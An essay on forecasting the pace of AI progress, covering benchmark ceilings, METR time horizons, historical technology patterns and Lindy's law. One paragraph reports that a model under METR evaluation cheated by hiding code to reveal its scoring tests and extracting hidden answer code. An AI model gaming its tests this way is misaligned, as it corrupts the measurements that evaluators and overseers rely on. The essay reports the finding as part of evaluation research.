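Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the axis. A logistic curve has one when the horizon is plotted in hours, but none on a logarithmic axis, where its slope falls from the start. At the inflection point on the hours axis, the horizon takes twice as long to double as it did at first. Forecasters who disagree about which axis to use can therefore still check whether the doubling time is getting longer.

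Percentage scores cause the opposite confusion. In March 2026, the management professor Ethan Mollick drew exponential curves through four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* notes that the curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, doubled every 237 days and would pass the maximum of 100 per cent in late April. On another benchmark, the last eight models all scored below the fitted curve, a sign that it had the wrong shape. The article is right that an exponential can't describe such scores for long, but it also treats them as evidence that AI improvement is slowing, even though a ceiling on the test would produce the same shape.

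Both the index and the horizon show an acceleration in 2024, which could come from changes in the tests. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about that time, and their fitted curves are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. They separate models of similar ability more sharply, so steady progress could look faster on them. METR's tasks may have had the same effect, because its measurements moved from very short tasks to longer ones as models improved. This explanation is unproven, but it means that the index and the horizon are not independent evidence of an acceleration. Similar changes in the tests could also hide a real slowdown.

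### Longer tasks, cheating and judgement

By 2026, METR was finding it hard to measure the best models. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget.

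In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

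At least for tasks that a program can check, these results count against the second forecast by Ge and colleagues, in which growth levels off from the middle of 2026. They also mean that a slow phase may begin at different times for different kinds of task. METR had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. He compares forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecast. Four months is a short period, and he is comparing one company's everyday work with a fixed set of test tasks. But one would expect a gap in this direction, because benchmark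 designers favour tasks with clear answers and developers can train on similar ones.

Most forecasters also never see the scores of unreleased models. A METR report on Anthropic, which thezvi discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi notes that the scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration.

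### How earlier technologies developed

Since curves fitted to AI scores are so ambiguous, some researchers look at other technologies. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes regularities he noticed while working on such cases for AI Impacts. The first version of a technology is usually terrible:

- The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship.
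- The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message about as long as two tweets, and failed after three weeks.
- The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient.

Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors sacrifice everything else to reach one goal. Engineers who adapted a bomber to cross the Atlantic needed range, so they gave up its ability to carry weapons. The clearest counterexample he knows is the nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project's engineers had very little material and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many practical problems before they tested the basic principle.

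Progress then often speeds up, because a poor first version leaves many easy improvements. The performance of long-distance communications doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every 10 years between 1800 and 1945, and every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Computer hardware, by contrast, improved smoothly through several changes of technology.

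Fast early progress therefore has a plausible cause, but the examples show no standard length for the fast phase. It lasted at least 15 years for the laser, whereas the winning error rate on ImageNet fell quickly for about three. Korzekwa also said that he had not checked the patterns rigorously, and he put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at about 50 per cent. Most of his cases were first suggested for AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps, which favoured technologies with clear measures of progress.

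That study measures a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 points a year and stands at 50. If a new device reaches 72 a year later, it beats the expected 52 by 20 points, or 10 years of progress, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. If lesser-known advances had already raised the earlier rate to 5 points a year, the same device would be only 3.4 years ahead. Korzekwa found that such advances were common and often made a famous breakthrough look much less sudden.

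By the same calculation, AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. The winning ImageNet error had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4. That lead is far below the threshold, although two contests are a weak baseline for a trend. The method can also measure a jump only after it has happened, and it can't predict how long the fast progress that follows will last.

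### How long to expect a trend to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but denies that this helps anyone predict when. He gives three examples of forecasters who expected a bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for growth in solar power. The third example is the paper by Ge and colleagues.

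Alexander thinks the best remedy is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how many people can still catch a disease can predict when an epidemic will slow, and an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a type of jet engine. Where such knowledge is missing, he proposes Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of ending within the next x years:

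chance = x/(T+x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent, and the chance that it ends within seven years is one half.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks the current trend began with o1-preview in September 2024 would set T to about 1.7 years, which would raise the chance of an end within two years to 54 per cent. The rule gives no way to choose between the two dates.

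Readers raised other objections. Lindy's law suits books, which don't wear out, but not people, since someone aged 100 will not live to 200. It assumes that lifetimes follow a particular statistical distribution, and nobody has shown that technological trends do. People also tend to hear about a trend once it is well advanced, so the point at which they ask how much longer it will last is not random. Alexander's defenders answered that the rule is meant to apply only when the forecaster knows nothing more useful.

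Several readers thought Alexander had overlooked the most important point in his own example of aircraft speed. The record rose because propellers, jets and later engines each followed an S-curve, and it stopped rising when nobody developed another type of engine. One reader gave the example of nails, whose price fell by more than 90 per cent through a series of innovations but stopped falling in the mid-20th century. On this view, as in the second model by Ge and colleagues, a forecaster has to predict whether people will keep developing new techniques. Another reader replied that successive S-curves still add up to exponential growth, which is what matters to the people it affects.

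Alexander's examples are also one-sided. They show that people sometimes predict a slowdown much too early, but not how often. Some exponential trends do slow down, as world population growth has since its rate peaked about 60 years ago.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about AI. Both groups underestimated its progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters also gave about a 9 per cent chance to the scores that models achieved on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and experts gave about 21 per cent.

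These questions were few and closely related, so a single surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, could have made several forecasts wrong at once. The forecasters also predicted scores rather than how the pace of progress would change, so a forecast that was too low doesn't show that the forecaster expected a slow phase.

People who extended trends made similar mistakes. METR's original paper of March 2025 reported that the horizon had been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have grown 2.4-fold in nine months, but METR says it grew about sixfold, doubling every three and a half months. Researchers close to the subject also expected less than they found. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's report on Anthropic put the factor at about two. Forecasters on Metaculus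 erred in the opposite direction, expecting an early win in Alexander's image bet that did not come.

Few forecasts of a slowdown are precise enough to score. One reader of an article about AI timelines expected progress to plateau by the end of 2025 unless a new architecture succeeded at scale, but Epoch's index kept rising well into 2026. The ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' first curve proved too low within a month. We can't conclude much about forecasters in general from these two cases, because no one has systematically collected such predictions and scored them all.

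### Which signs came early

Forecasters have been able to predict a slowdown most reliably when scores on a test were nearing the maximum. After the 2015 ImageNet contest, it was clear that the yearly gains in points had to shrink, but forecasters could conclude from this only that progress in the scores would slow.

Compute budgets were the closest thing to an early warning of a slower phase in the technology itself. Epoch AI published its forecast about compute for reasoning training in May 2025, near the start of the lull after o3. But the lull came sooner than the forecast implied and soon ended, so the match may be a coincidence. Outsiders would also struggle to use this sign again without the companies' unpublished compute figures.

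Neither fitted curves nor expert doubt has reliably predicted a change in the pace of progress. Korzekwa found that specialists usually disagreed about which methods would work right up to a major advance. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

Early, imperfect versions of a technique sometimes precede a fast phase. Parti preceded GPT-4o by three years, and convolutional networks existed long before AlexNet. These precursors are easy to recognise afterwards. To use them in a forecast, forecasters would also have to count the weak first versions that never led to anything. Neither Korzekwa's examples nor the AI cases include that count.
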